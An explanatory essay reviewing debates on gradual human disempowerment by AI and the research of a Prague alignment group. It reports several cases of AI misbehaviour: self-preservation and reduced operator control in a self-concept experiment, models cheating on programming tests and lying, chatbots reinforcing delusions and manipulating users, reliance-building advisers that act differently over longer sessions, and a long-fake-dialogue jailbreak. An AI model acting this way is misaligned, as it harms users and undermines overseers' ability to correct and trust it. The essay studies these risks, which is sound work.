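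He found this coherent but unlikely. Cultures often change because older generations die, and he does not expect that to happen in the world he is describing. He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of AIs could spend those years improving alignment, unless they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work, in which case the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

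The claim that even the most powerful people would lose influence is the weakest part of the original argument, and Kulveit's reply does not describe in detail how they would lose it. Whether they would affects what to do, even though most of the world's population loses out either way. Someone who fears a small elite will want to limit what governments and AI companies can do with their systems. Giving the leaders of those institutions firmer control over their AIs would help only if the danger were that they too might lose control.

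### Well-aligned advisers would warn people in time

Davidson argues that if developers solved alignment, they could also build truthful assistants far more capable than any human expert. A president or chief executive could ask where current policy was leading and get an honest answer. A gradual loss of influence would also give people years to study the problem with ever better tools, whereas a coup or an AI takeover might not become visible until it was too late to resist. He concludes that most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

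He goes further and questions whether people should want to keep making the decisions. He thinks humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions over to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. He compares human decision-makers in such a world to a ten-year-old in charge of important choices.

AI advice helps only if leaders act on it. Political leaders already appoint bad advisers and ignore good ones, and a better adviser does not make them listen. Even rival leaders who listen to accurate advice may keep racing, because both sides would gain from slowing down together but whichever side slows down alone will lose. To stop, they need an agreement that each can check and enforce. If half of the relevant governments let their AIs negotiate a treaty and the rest refuse, the race goes on. Some leaders might also knowingly accept disempowerment,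 preferring a hundred years of wealth and power to control over what happens afterwards.

People might not get honest AI advisers, and Davidson describes how this could happen. Customers like flattery, companies dislike products that make them look bad, and governments want to hear that their competitive policies are justified, so the market might stop supplying AI that tells uncomfortable truths. He thinks this is less likely than it sounds, because AI has to be truthful where users can check it, and that truthfulness may carry over to matters they cannot check.

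Mowshowitz, who is far more pessimistic, also agrees that asking a well-aligned AI how to prevent gradual disempowerment "could work". But he worries that people may first take irreversible steps, such as releasing very powerful systems to everyone. That is a good reason not to postpone everything. Davidson's advice to wait is safest for problems that people can still undo after noticing them.

### Societies would resist and change course

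Petr Jedlička raises a different kind of objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He complains that Kulveit and colleagues show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He makes the same complaint about a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička works in Prague at the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, which also co-runs ACS's host institute.

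Jedlička calls both scenarios technologically deterministic. Strong technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. A weaker form allows society some influence but still treats technology as the main force. As evidence, he cites the feedback in both scenarios, where he says each change makes the next loss more likely and nothing pushes the other way.

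He proposes several mechanisms that could do so, starting with interpretation. People act on what they believe is happening, and their actions can have real effects even if the belief is false. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. The public may similarly blame AI for layoffs that had other causes, and politicians will still have to deal with the anger.

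Beliefs of this kind can lead people to organise. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines from 1830 to 1834. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", whom it has displaced. Displaced workers may be harder to ignore this time, because many will be skilled professionals who know how to organise.

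Institutions could also make countries develop differently. Early choices can be very hard to reverse, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railway companies over track width. Choices about how today's models work and who may use them could have similarly lasting effects. Jedlička expects the European Union to absorb job losses better than the United States because it has a stronger tradition of social protection, and he expects the Chinese Communist Party to control more tightly how companies deploy AI. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be as global and uniform as Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

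His last group of mechanisms is psychological. People may bond with AI companions and come to defend them. He cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak. But people who feel that someone is taking away a freedom often want it more, which psychologists call reactance. An AI that constantly guides and monitors its users could produce both devoted supporters and angry opponents.

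Jedlička builds the idea of a social singularity from these pieces. The technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold, such as an explosion in machine intelligence, after which the world changes beyond recognition. A social singularity is an abrupt change in society that people bring about because they expect that threshold. The reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protests and regulatory delays do not qualify. It could come before the technology arrives. It might stop AI development, it might fail, or the authorities might suppress it and end up stronger than before. A prediction of disaster, such as *Gradual Disempowerment*, could therefore help to prevent the disaster.

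Kulveit and colleagues' claim that the economy, culture and the state depend on one another is a partial answer, since opposition in one could fail without support from the others. They considered revolt only briefly. According to Jedlička, they assume that security forces equipped with AI would prevent a revolution.

But resistance can spread through the same links. A strike can lead to a law, the law can change what companies build, and a visible success can persuade more people to join in. Whether resistance spreads depends on how much bargaining power people still have when they start to resist. Jedlička's mechanisms should be strongest early, when AI has displaced enough people to cause anger but employers still need the rest. The original argument is strongest later, once a general strike would cause little disruption.

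His historical cases are not very reassuring either, since he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the machines stayed. He gives no probabilities, does not say when one mechanism would outweigh another, and allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. His charge of determinism is slightly overstated, since Kulveit and colleagues describe a risk and propose ways to reduce it. Still, he is right that they say much more about how pressure to replace people would build than about how people would respond.

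### Can people keep their influence if no one needs their work?

These disputes depend on whether people can keep their influence once the economy no longer needs their work, whether societies will resist in time, and whether the danger remains even if each AI is well aligned. No one has direct evidence on the first question, because every society so far has needed human work. Retirees keep political influence after they stop working, but they live among workers whom the state does need, many of them their own children. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil revenue, but its government still needs teachers, soldiers and tax officials.

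The closest thing to a running measurement of gradual disempowerment is labour's share of national income. Kulveit and colleagues put the American figure at about 60% of GDP. Economists usually get a number of that size by adding employees' wages and benefits to an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work. A narrower measure leaves out the self-employed and divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, which in principle equals GDP. In the United States, this narrower share has ranged between roughly half and three fifths since the Second World War. Most of the gap between the paper's 60% and a recent value near 50% on the narrower measure comes from the difference in definitions, not from a fall in labour's share.

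A further fall in either measure would not by itself show that AI was the cause, because both declined in the United States in the 2000s, long before chatbots. It would show that workers were receiving a smaller part of income, but not whether they had lost influence, which is what the critics care about.

A better test would compare countries. If labour's share of income fell sharply in several democracies but voters could still change policy and public services remained good, that would support Davidson and others who think ownership and law can protect people even when the economy no longer needs their labour. If governments that drew most of their revenue from AI companies became less responsive to citizens than similar governments that did not, that would support Kulveit and colleagues.

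### Will societies push back in time?

People have already begun to resist. Jedlička lists hunger strikes against frontier AI development, attempts to sabotage models by feeding them bad data, and the Writers Guild of America's 2023 campaign for rules on the use of AI in film and television. These cases show that the public is not entirely passive, but they are weak evidence of whether opposition can grow faster than the industry. Jedlička accepts that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

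The number of protests is a poor test of the argument, because Kulveit and colleagues can accept that many people will object. They predict that competition will gradually overcome the objections. A stronger test is whether a restriction survives after a rival company or country refuses to copy it. Restrictions that last for years and that others eventually adopt would support Jedlička's side. If governments instead keep weakening them for fear of falling behind, that would support the original argument, even if the public stays hostile to AI.

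### Does the danger remain when each AI is aligned?

Research on this question has so far mainly studied individuals and their AI advisers. Sharma and colleagues, who needed a definition of disempowerment that applies to a single conversation, call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. For example, someone deciding whether to support a building project in a forest might wrongly come to believe that the forest is scrubland. She might instead let an AI pressure her into caring less about the forest, or send the authorities an AI-written comment that does not express her view.

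Losing a skill does not by itself count as disempowerment under this definition. A sailor who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still see the world accurately and act on her values. The definition also excludes people who do both but have little influence on the world around them, which is the situation *Gradual Disempowerment* mostly describes.

The researchers searched 1.5 million Claude conversations with Clio, an analysis tool designed to protect users' privacy. They could seldom observe what users valued or did afterwards, so they rated each conversation for its potential to disempower the user. The most common severe problem, potential distortion of the user's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which the researchers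 treat as raising the risk. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

In some cases, Claude confirmed users' elaborate theories that others were persecuting them. It also wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word, with instructions such as how many hours to wait before replying. Some users later regretted sending AI-drafted messages, and one wrote "it wasn't me".

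The trend and the users' reactions are more relevant to the dispute than the overall rate. Among conversations on which users had submitted feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the mix of people who send feedback may have changed. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The team also tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will like and can guide an AI's training. The model sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

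This weakens the hope that honest advisers will appear because people want them. Users may approve of an answer they later regret following, and a company that trains its AI on their approval may then get more answers like it. The study cannot show that people are losing influence over institutions, since it covers separate chats with one company's product. Davidson could also fairly object that an AI that confirms a user's delusions is misaligned, so the cases reveal little about the aligned advisers he has in mind.

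In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), Adam Oberman of McGill University in Montreal studies an AI adviser mathematically. He argues that people's freedom to ignore an AI that can only talk makes it safe in a single exchange, but may not keep it safe over a long relationship. His example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so she gets into the habit of following them without checking, and a year later she cannot find the way alone, even though her goals have not changed.

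In the model, ε is the fraction of the time that the person does what the adviser says. The rest of the time she does what she would have done anyway. After each round, ε changes as follows:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η measures how strongly the adviser's message builds reliance, for example by flattering the person, and δ is the rate at which reliance fades. The factor (1 − ε) slows growth as the person approaches complete reliance. If η is 0.1, δ is 0.02 and the person starts with no reliance, she follows the advice 39% of the time after five rounds, 60% after ten and 77% after twenty, and the figure levels off at 83%. If the adviser then stops encouraging her, her reliance takes about 34 rounds to fall by half.

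Oberman defines a person's power as the best result she can guarantee whatever her adviser says. He proves that more reliance on the adviser never increases this power and can reduce it, provided the adviser can recommend anything she could have done herself. This is a worst-case measure, so a person can lose power in his sense even if her adviser never abuses its position.

He then asks when an adviser should build reliance to maximize its reward, if that reward is the person's approval in each round. Building reliance is an investment that brings more influence later, so it becomes worthwhile once the adviser gives enough weight to the future. In one worked example, the best strategy never includes building reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen, though the exact switching point depends on the numbers chosen. A developer could therefore test an adviser in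 short sessions, find nothing wrong, and then see it behave differently with the same reward once it remembers users for longer.

In the model, an externally enforced limit on the adviser's influence also limits how much of her guarantee the person can lose. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. Neither safeguard recovers what she has already lost by following advice. Measuring her reliance only at product launch is not enough, because it can grow afterwards. Checking whether each message changes her behaviour can also fail, since an adviser can build trust by recommending exactly what she was going to do.

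Oberman's results are proofs about a simplified person who either obeys the advice or ignores it. She cannot use it to form a better plan, for instance by guessing from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead. Her goals never change, although a real adviser might change them. Good advice often works by helping people form better plans, so the model may exaggerate the danger from an adviser that explains its reasons. Like Sharma and colleagues, Oberman studies one person and one AI, whereas Kulveit's claim is about what happens when every company and ministry has an AI that serves it well.

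To test that claim, researchers would have to spend several years following organisations that use reliable AI. Davidson's view would gain support if managers, officials and voters continued to overrule the systems when they disagreed with them, and if those decisions took effect. Kulveit's would gain support if each system kept passing its owner's tests while objections from the people around it had less and less effect.

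## Aligning systems made of many agents

If people can lose influence even when every AI obeys its owner, alignment researchers have to choose between studying a single model and what its developer wants from it, and studying the whole population of AIs, people and institutions. Most study single models, and ACS considers this focus too narrow.

### The case for working on one model at a time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about misaligned AI for more than two decades, made the most forceful version of this case in a comment on ACS's launch announcement. He argued that the problem of aligning one AI with its developers is far harder and far deadlier than any other. In his view, if developers build something much smarter than people and get its goals wrong, it kills everyone, whatever institutions surround it. He also argued that the skills don't transfer, because someone who can win over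 governments or keep a laboratory's staff loyal has learned almost nothing about how to train a safe mind. He suspected that people move to the social problems because those look less hopeless.

People who don't share his pessimism can still agree with his priorities, because work on single models gets measurable results. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, for instance at following their developers' written specifications. But the improvement is too slow for the rising stakes, and attackers can still trick the models. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, lists alarming behaviour in early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions. One often cheated on programming tests and another lied a lot. Yet his essay *Alignment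 is not solved* (2026) is subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable".

There is also an argument for aligning individual AIs first. Plans for a population of AIs depend on developers being able to get one AI to do what anybody wants, and AIs that do so could help people with the remaining problems, as Davidson argues. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reflects a similar choice. It names four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks), but its technical plan covers only misuse and misalignment.

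### Why ACS studies the whole population

The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) uses the term "alignment interface" for the boundary between two systems with different goals, such as a developer and its AI, or a company and the state. Researchers usually pick one interface and assume that the others barely affect it. ACS expects them to affect one another strongly. For example, an AI that is very good at modelling and persuading people would change politics even if it served its owner perfectly.

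Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, two philosophers outside the group, describe a conflict of this kind in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025). They accept that misaligned AGI could be catastrophic, but argue that aligned AGI would give people a powerful tool for causing catastrophes on purpose. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that danger, but that researchers could in principle find techniques that don't, so the conflict may not be permanent.

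Kulveit's reply to Yudkowsky was mainly about the pace of AI progress. He thinks Yudkowsky pictures politics much like today's until one system suddenly becomes strong enough to take over. Kulveit expects AI to improve more continuously, so that even the strongest system stays weaker than the rest of the world combined and the rest of the world fights back. One reader who shared Yudkowsky's reaction doubted that this was the real disagreement. Another objected that Kulveit had bundled several assumptions, including that progress will be slow and that people can build models strong enough to help with alignment but too weak to be dangerous. This objection is a good one, since either assumption could be true without the other. ACS's programme mostly depends on a weaker claim, that no single system will soon dominate all the others.

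The group also sees a many-agent problem when one AI serves one person. The 2022 announcement describes a person as several parts with different wants, a shared picture of the world and some way of combining the wants into a decision. An AI serving that person has to choose which wants count. If consistent people are easier to serve, the AI might also push its users to become more consistent. The founders considered this dangerous and understudied.

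On the AXRP podcast, Kulveit gave the example of Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a *New York Times* journalist that his marriage was empty and he should leave his wife. Most people called this blatant misalignment, and Kulveit doesn't dispute that. But Microsoft had told the model to be engaging, and the journalist presumably wanted a juicy story, and he got one. If an AI receives conflicting wishes and no rule for resolving them, almost anything it does will satisfy one of them.

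### Hierarchical agency in a firm

Kulveit calls something an agent if people can describe its behaviour briefly and usefully by attributing beliefs and goals to it, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance. For example, "the cat is chasing the mouse" replaces a very long physical description of the cat. By this definition, a company is usually an agent and a random crowd usually isn't. In hierarchical agency, both the whole and the smaller parts inside it are agents in this sense.

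In a hypothetical insurance firm that wants to make a profit, the sales department wants to sell policies and the claims department wants to keep payouts low. Each department's manager gets an AI agent that does exactly what the manager asks. The sales agent promises generous cover, the claims agent rejects every doubtful claim, and both managers meet their targets. Customers then leave and the firm fails, even though each AI was aligned with its user.

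The firm can also be in conflict with its staff. Suppose it would gain €1,000 if Jana, a claims handler, worked an extra weekend, and she values her free weekend at €800. They can agree on any payment between those sums, and ordinary game theory describes that bargain well. But suppose the firm spends a year persuading its staff that the company is their family, until Jana counts its gains as her own. She now works the weekend for nothing and feels €200 better off, although by her old values she has lost €800.

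Game theory can analyse Jana before or after the change, but it normally takes the players' preferences as given, so it can't be used to tell whether the firm exploited her or she found something worth belonging to. Kulveit's own example is a cult, whose members approve of what they do although the group has taken over much of their ability to act for themselves. He contrasts it with a well-functioning family, which leaves its members more capable than they would be alone.

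The AI agents make these conflicts more serious. A firm needs a year to change Jana's loyalties but can retrain or re-instruct an AI agent much faster. Departments compete with the firm for employees' loyalty, and they could compete for AI agents' loyalty in the same way. Once those agents do most of the firm's thinking, the firm also has less reason to treat Jana well, which would be an example of gradual disempowerment within one company.

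In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Kulveit set out what a formal theory would need. He wrote the piece as a conversation with Claude because several attempts at an ordinary introduction never got past drafts. The theory should treat an employee, her department and the firm as the same kind of mathematical object, so that it works at any scale. These objects need beliefs and goals, including goals about other levels, such as a firm wanting more loyal staff. The theory must also be able to describe conflicts between levels, for instance when the whole gains agency at the expense of its parts. He thinks each existing theory meets only some of these requirements.

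| Theory | What it can describe in the firm | What it misses, in Kulveit's view |
|---|---|---|
| Game theory | Bargaining or rivalry between two employees, or between two firms | The relation between a firm and the people who make it up |
| Social choice theory, which studies how groups combine preferences | How the staff's votes produce a decision | The decision is not an agent, and the theory has no easy way to express what the firm wants from its staff |
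| Models of markets and traders | Influence in both directions, since traders set prices and prices guide traders | Advice, side deals and most other ways in which people affect each other |
| Cartesian frames, which divide the world into an agent and its environment | Which choices are open to whom | Goals and desires |

He may underrate what economists have done. A reader of the 2022 announcement pointed out that organisational economics includes a lot of game theory about firms and their employees, managers and contractors. Much of it would explain Jana's overtime pay better than it would explain her change of heart. The reader added that economists had struggled to find simple solutions, perhaps because firms are complicated, which suggests that a theory as compact as game theory will be hard to find.

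Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, have built part of such a theory. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which can stand for what it expects and for what it favours. A group of agents gets a distribution of the same kind:

group probability of an outcome ∝ p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × …

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the members give to the outcome, and w₁ and w₂ are the members' weights, which add to one. A member scores each outcome by the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. It benefits from joining if the group's outcomes score better on average than its own would.

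Suppose the sales and claims departments have equal weight and both give 90% probability to paying claims fairly. Sales gives 7% to overpaying and 3% to underpaying, and claims does the reverse. The formula gives the firm about 90.8% for fair payment and 4.6% each for overpaying and underpaying. Both departments' average scores rise slightly, from −0.386 to −0.381, because the firm is a little more likely than either department alone to do what both like best.

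Lee and colleagues prove that all members can benefit in this way only if there are at least three possible outcomes. With two outcomes, the group's probability for each lies between its members' probabilities, so someone gets less of what they favour. They also prove that simply averaging the distributions never benefits everyone. The theory uses one kind of object at every level, as Kulveit asked. But the formula takes the members' distributions as given, so by itself it can't describe a firm that tries to change Jana's distribution.

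Kulveit would ultimately like to define "kindness" mathematically, so that people could specify what it means for an institution to treat its members well when it no longer needs them. Nobody has done this, and few people are trying. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* estimates that five to ten full-time researchers, including Kulveit, work on the whole agenda of deciding what kinds of system alignment should apply to.

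Engineers may not have to wait for a theory. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) argues that a group of unreliable AI agents can behave reliably if its structure limits what each agent can see and remember, much as companies separate duties to prevent fraud. The insurance firm could hide sales targets from the agent that decides claims and have a third agent check the decisions. This helps a group serve its stated purpose, but the purpose itself may not be good for Jana.

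### Active inference and language models

Kulveit hopes the missing mathematics can be built on active inference, a neuroscience theory that Karl Friston and others developed. It appeals to him because it represents beliefs and goals as roughly the same kind of thing, and because its more brain-like versions let higher and lower levels influence each other.

According to the theory, a brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and tries to keep its errors small. If you expect to be holding a cup of tea and aren't, you can correct the error by dropping the expectation or by picking up the cup. The theory's bold claim is that the same calculation governs both. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) quotes a summary in which such an agent chooses its actions by supposing that it has reached its goal and working out which actions most probably led there.

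An agent that only wanted accurate predictions would seek out predictable surroundings and do little else. According to the theory, people do more than this because evolution fixed some of their predictions permanently. A person's brain can't learn to expect a dangerously low body temperature, so if she gets that cold, the prediction error persists until she warms up. Over time she also learns to expect to wear a jacket on cold days, and that expectation works as a goal. Kulveit says neuroscientists now broadly accept the theory's account of perception but disagree about extending it to action. He is unsure about attempts to apply the theory to all living things.

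*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) applies active inference to language models. A model in training resembles a brain that is only perceiving, because it predicts text and adjusts when it is wrong. Once it is in use, its answers are actions, since people publish them, follow their advice or feed them into other software. But the model mostly doesn't learn what effects these actions have. The paper lists three ways this gap might close, each faster than the one before: the model's published text could end up in its successor's training data, developers could train later versions on its conversations, or the model could learn continuously while in use.

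Kulveit and colleagues predict that faster feedback will, even if nobody intends it, make models more like agents, which change the world to fit their predictions. They also expect models to become more self-aware. They compare a language model to a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras. She could look for someone with her hair colour, but she would find herself on the screens fastest by waving.

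Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that a chatbot already sees the results of its actions, because each word it writes becomes part of the text it reads next. Kulveit largely agreed, but said that the model retains none of this after the conversation, and that its deepest picture of the world comes from training in which it never acted. Filan also noted that people can strip the safety training from a very large model for less than $100, so that training can't closely resemble evolution's fixed predictions. Kulveit accepted that it is much shallower.

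The predictions are testable, but so far the evidence doesn't favour active inference over simpler explanations. Kulveit notes that other companies' models often call themselves ChatGPT, as he would expect if models infer their identity from text about language models. But imitating that text would produce the same mistake. Models have also become much more like agents since 2023, but developers deliberately trained them to act. A better test would be to train otherwise identical models on data containing different amounts of their predecessors' writing, then compare how well they recognise themselves and how strongly they act to influence events.

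### Kulveit's three-layer model

The best-known product of ACS's work on the psychology of large language models (LLMs) is *A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology*, which Kulveit posted in December 2024 and wrote with the help of Claude. It divides a chatbot into three layers:

- The surface layer consists of near-reflexes, such as a stock refusal in response to a joke that contains an alarming word.
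- The character layer is the stable personality that developers train. Claude keeps its character for much the same reason that Gandalf doesn't end *The Lord of the Rings* by calling magic a superstition: the text so far makes it extremely improbable.
- The predictive ground layer is the underlying machinery that predicts text. It models the user as well as the character, and it doesn't hold values in the way the character does.

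In longer conversations, the character can often override a reflex. The ground layer can in turn override the character. If a user pastes in a very long fake dialogue in which an assistant answers harmful questions, the model may answer the next one too, because an answer is now the most likely continuation.

Kulveit thinks safety researchers should care which layer is self-aware. When they test whether Claude behaves differently if it thinks it is facing retraining, they examine the character. He thinks the ground layer might recognise the whole situation as an experiment while the character does not. He offers no evidence that this has happened.

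Kulveit calls his three-layer model a rough sketch from long experience with chatbots and admits that nobody has the tools to verify it. He supports it with "retrodictions", explanations of behaviour he had already seen. The model may become true because future chatbots will learn from text that describes them as having three layers. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) have since gathered evidence for a related idea, that a model first learns to simulate many characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Their evidence comes from models' behaviour and internal workings. It supports Kulveit's distinction between a character and the machinery that produces it, but that distinction doesn't require exactly three layers.

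### What a model means by "I"

In his post, Kulveit asks whether Claude is the model, the model in a particular conversation, or a whole lineage of models. The answer could affect safety, because a system that identifies with one version of a model might see that version's deletion as its own end, while a system that identifies with the lineage might not mind.

*The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, October 2026) tested whether such beliefs change what models choose. Hao and Ho took five open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and trained a separate copy of each for each of five self-conceptions: that the model was its weights (the numbers that training produces), one running instance, its model family, its goal or its preferences. They trained each copy on 1,200 short question-and-answer dialogues that said what the model was and when it would end, and filtered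 out any text that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement. They then gave the models hypothetical choices, usually 64 times per scenario, and averaged the results over the five models.

| Self-conception | Change in refusals to let the thing it identifies with end (percentage points) | Says an identical copy is itself | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated system | Trains its successor as its own continuation |
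|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | under 1% | 47% | 58% | 4% |
| Weights | +45 | 70% | 74% | 18% | 11% |
| Instance | +52 | 0% | 11% | 5% | 10% |
| Family | +27 | 39% | 74% | 28% | 48% |
| Goal | +8 | 80% | 95% | 52% | 44% |
| Preferences | +24 | 83% | 84% | 13% | 43% |

After the training, a model that identified with its weights objected far more often to their deletion, but accepted a shutdown in 74% of cases if an identical copy kept running. In 14 of 20 comparisons, models became less likely to object to the loss of things they did not identify with. Models that could exist in several places at once approved making a copy of themselves that had no practical use 42% to 53% of the time, compared with 15% for the original models.

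The most worrying results came from the successor scenario, which asked models to configure a more capable successor. The original models chose one that would follow the human operator 96% of the time, while models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so 41% to 46% of the time.

These results are answers to multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and no model could copy itself or build anything. Hao and Ho used a small set of dialogues and ran the training once for each model and self-conception. The dialogues also defined when the models would "end". People seldom use that word neutrally about themselves, so the models may have learned some of the usual aversion along with the definition. Still, 72 of 75 comparisons for the things models identified with were in the predicted direction, which is hard to attribute to chance.

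The two researchers who ran the experiment work at Emory University in Atlanta, and their paper gives no Czech affiliation. It cites a 2026 paper on AI identity, which Douglas and Kulveit wrote with four others, as a source for the idea that "I" might mean a model's lineage. The Prague group therefore helped to frame the question that the experiment tested.

### Does complex-systems thinking produce usable results?

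A commenter on *Hierarchical Agency* doubted that a mathematical theory was the right aim. Economists, political scientists and psychologists use mathematics for parts of their subjects, the commenter wrote, but seldom rely on it for the overall analysis and combine many tools instead. The commenter worried that the culture of alignment research draws its most serious people towards formal methods, and asked whether the main question isn't simply whether the agents at the top of the hierarchy are aligned.

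Kulveit answered that "top" doesn't mean most powerful. A university's tea appreciation society, for example, is an agent made of people, but its members can do far more than it can. He also thinks alignment needs mathematics for a purpose that psychology doesn't have, which is to specify how an AI's values may change over time. He expects a formal specification to hold up better than an informal one as the AI becomes more intelligent. That explains why a theory would be valuable, but it isn't evidence that anyone will find one.

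His better defence, in the AXRP interview, is that network science and statistical physics have succeeded with systems of many parts. How the parts interact can matter so much that researchers can ignore most details of the parts, just as people can understand how a court works without knowing what coffee the judge likes. The analogy to these fields is strongest for something like a million copies of one model trading with one another, and much weaker for a few rival governments and AI companies, where a single unusual leader could change the outcome.

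The interaction experiments are the part of this programme that can fail most clearly. ACS released InterLab, a toolkit for running them, in January 2024. In one of its toy settings, AI agents negotiate the sale of a car. A chatbot that has learned to be helpful and obedient may overpay if it also obeys the seller's chatbot, and researchers can measure by how much and whether stronger models do better. Kulveit has suggested a similar test for a question from hierarchical agency, whether a compromise survives when the parties become smarter. Researchers would start from a position in a board game, make both players more skilled, and see whether their chances of winning change. ACS has also tested a simpler kind of interaction, in which a language model chooses between texts written by people and texts written by other models.

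## Do language models favour text written by language models?

If a shop, an employer or a journal lets a language model sort through offers, people who write their own may lose out to people or AI agents that use a model to write theirs. To test this, ACS looked for AI–AI bias, the tendency of language models to choose text written by language models over comparable human text. Laurito, Davis and colleagues posted the first results as *AI AI Bias* in July 2024 and published the full study, *AI–AI bias*, a year later in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Three of the full study's six authors (Gavenčiak, Böhm and Kulveit) worked at ACS, and a fourth, Peli Grietzer, worked at Arb Research, also in Prague.

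### The experiment

The design borrows from studies of job discrimination in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names. Here each item had one description by a person and one by a model, and nothing told the choosing model which was which. There were three kinds of item:

- **Products (109):** GPT-4 reduced an online seller's description to a bare list of facts, and a model wrote a new description from that list and the product's title.
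- **Scientific papers (100):** A model read the paper without its abstract and wrote a new abstract of roughly the same length.
- **Films (250):** A model wrote a plot summary from the title and year alone, so it had to rely on what it had learned about the film in training. The human summaries came from Wikipedia.

The films are the least controlled comparison, since the two summaries could differ in content as well as style.

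GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B wrote the descriptions and also chose between them. The prompts imitated ordinary requests, such as asking which product to recommend or which paper to include in a literature review.

Models often pick whichever option comes first. Llama chose the first-listed product 73% of the time. The team therefore showed each pair twice, in both orders. A model that always took the first text would then score exactly 50%, so position bias can't create a false preference. It can still make a real preference look weaker. If a model takes the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases, it will score only 58%.

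Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, faced the same choices without knowing who had written each text. Of the model-written texts, they judged only those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Item | Model that wrote the AI text | People chose the AI text | Language models chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
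| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

Rates also differed between the models doing the choosing. In the 2024 version, Mixtral 8x22B chose GPT-4's product descriptions 95% of the time and Qwen1.5 72B 83% of the time. GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's paper abstracts 70% of the time and Llama 3 70B 82% of the time. Qwen1.5 4B, a much smaller model, stayed close to chance on both. Every model in either version dates from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are out of date.

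### Why the human judges matter

A model might choose AI-written text because the text is better, so Laurito and colleagues count as bias only the amount by which models choose it more often than people do. For GPT-4's product descriptions, that gap is 53 percentage points, and quality is unlikely to explain it because people mostly preferred the human version. For GPT-4's abstracts, the gap is 17 points, and people liked the AI version too. For GPT-3.5's film summaries, there is no gap.

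The 2024 version called the result on papers inconclusive. It pointed out that an abstract is a sample of how the whole paper is written, so its style can be fair evidence about the paper. The published version instead treats all three experiments together as strong evidence of bias.

The human rates are probably a little low for a fair comparison, because the 2024 version counted judges' "no preference" answers in the total, whereas the team left out models' unclear answers. For GPT-3.5's product descriptions, the judges chose the AI text 94 times, the human text 185 times and neither 42 times. That gives 29%, or 34% without the undecided answers, which is still about half the models' rate. The size of the panel is a bigger weakness, because six research assistants per data set, none of them spending their own money, can't establish what buyers in general prefer. The team described the test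 as preliminary.

### Yu's criticism and the reply

Zekai Yu, a computer scientist in Hangzhou, questioned the interpretation in a letter to the journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025). Yu argued that the models might be reacting to a familiar style rather than to who the author was, and that human descriptions, especially amateur ones, might be less polished. Yu added that if developers train models to imitate effective communication, choosing text that communicates well could be efficient rather than prejudiced.

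Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that most of the human texts were not amateur work, since online sellers often hire professional writers and academics put a lot of effort into their abstracts. They also pointed out that the human judges chose differently from the models. If text is "effective" only at persuading other AIs, they wrote, that is the risk they set out to study. They accepted that style might explain the models' preference, but thought a model would still be wrong to treat prose style as evidence that a product was better.

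The reply is convincing about the harm, since a seller loses the sale whichever explanation is right. It is less convincing about quality, because sellers often hire professionals but may not have done so for these 109 descriptions. Both sides also agreed that larger and more varied human panels were needed.

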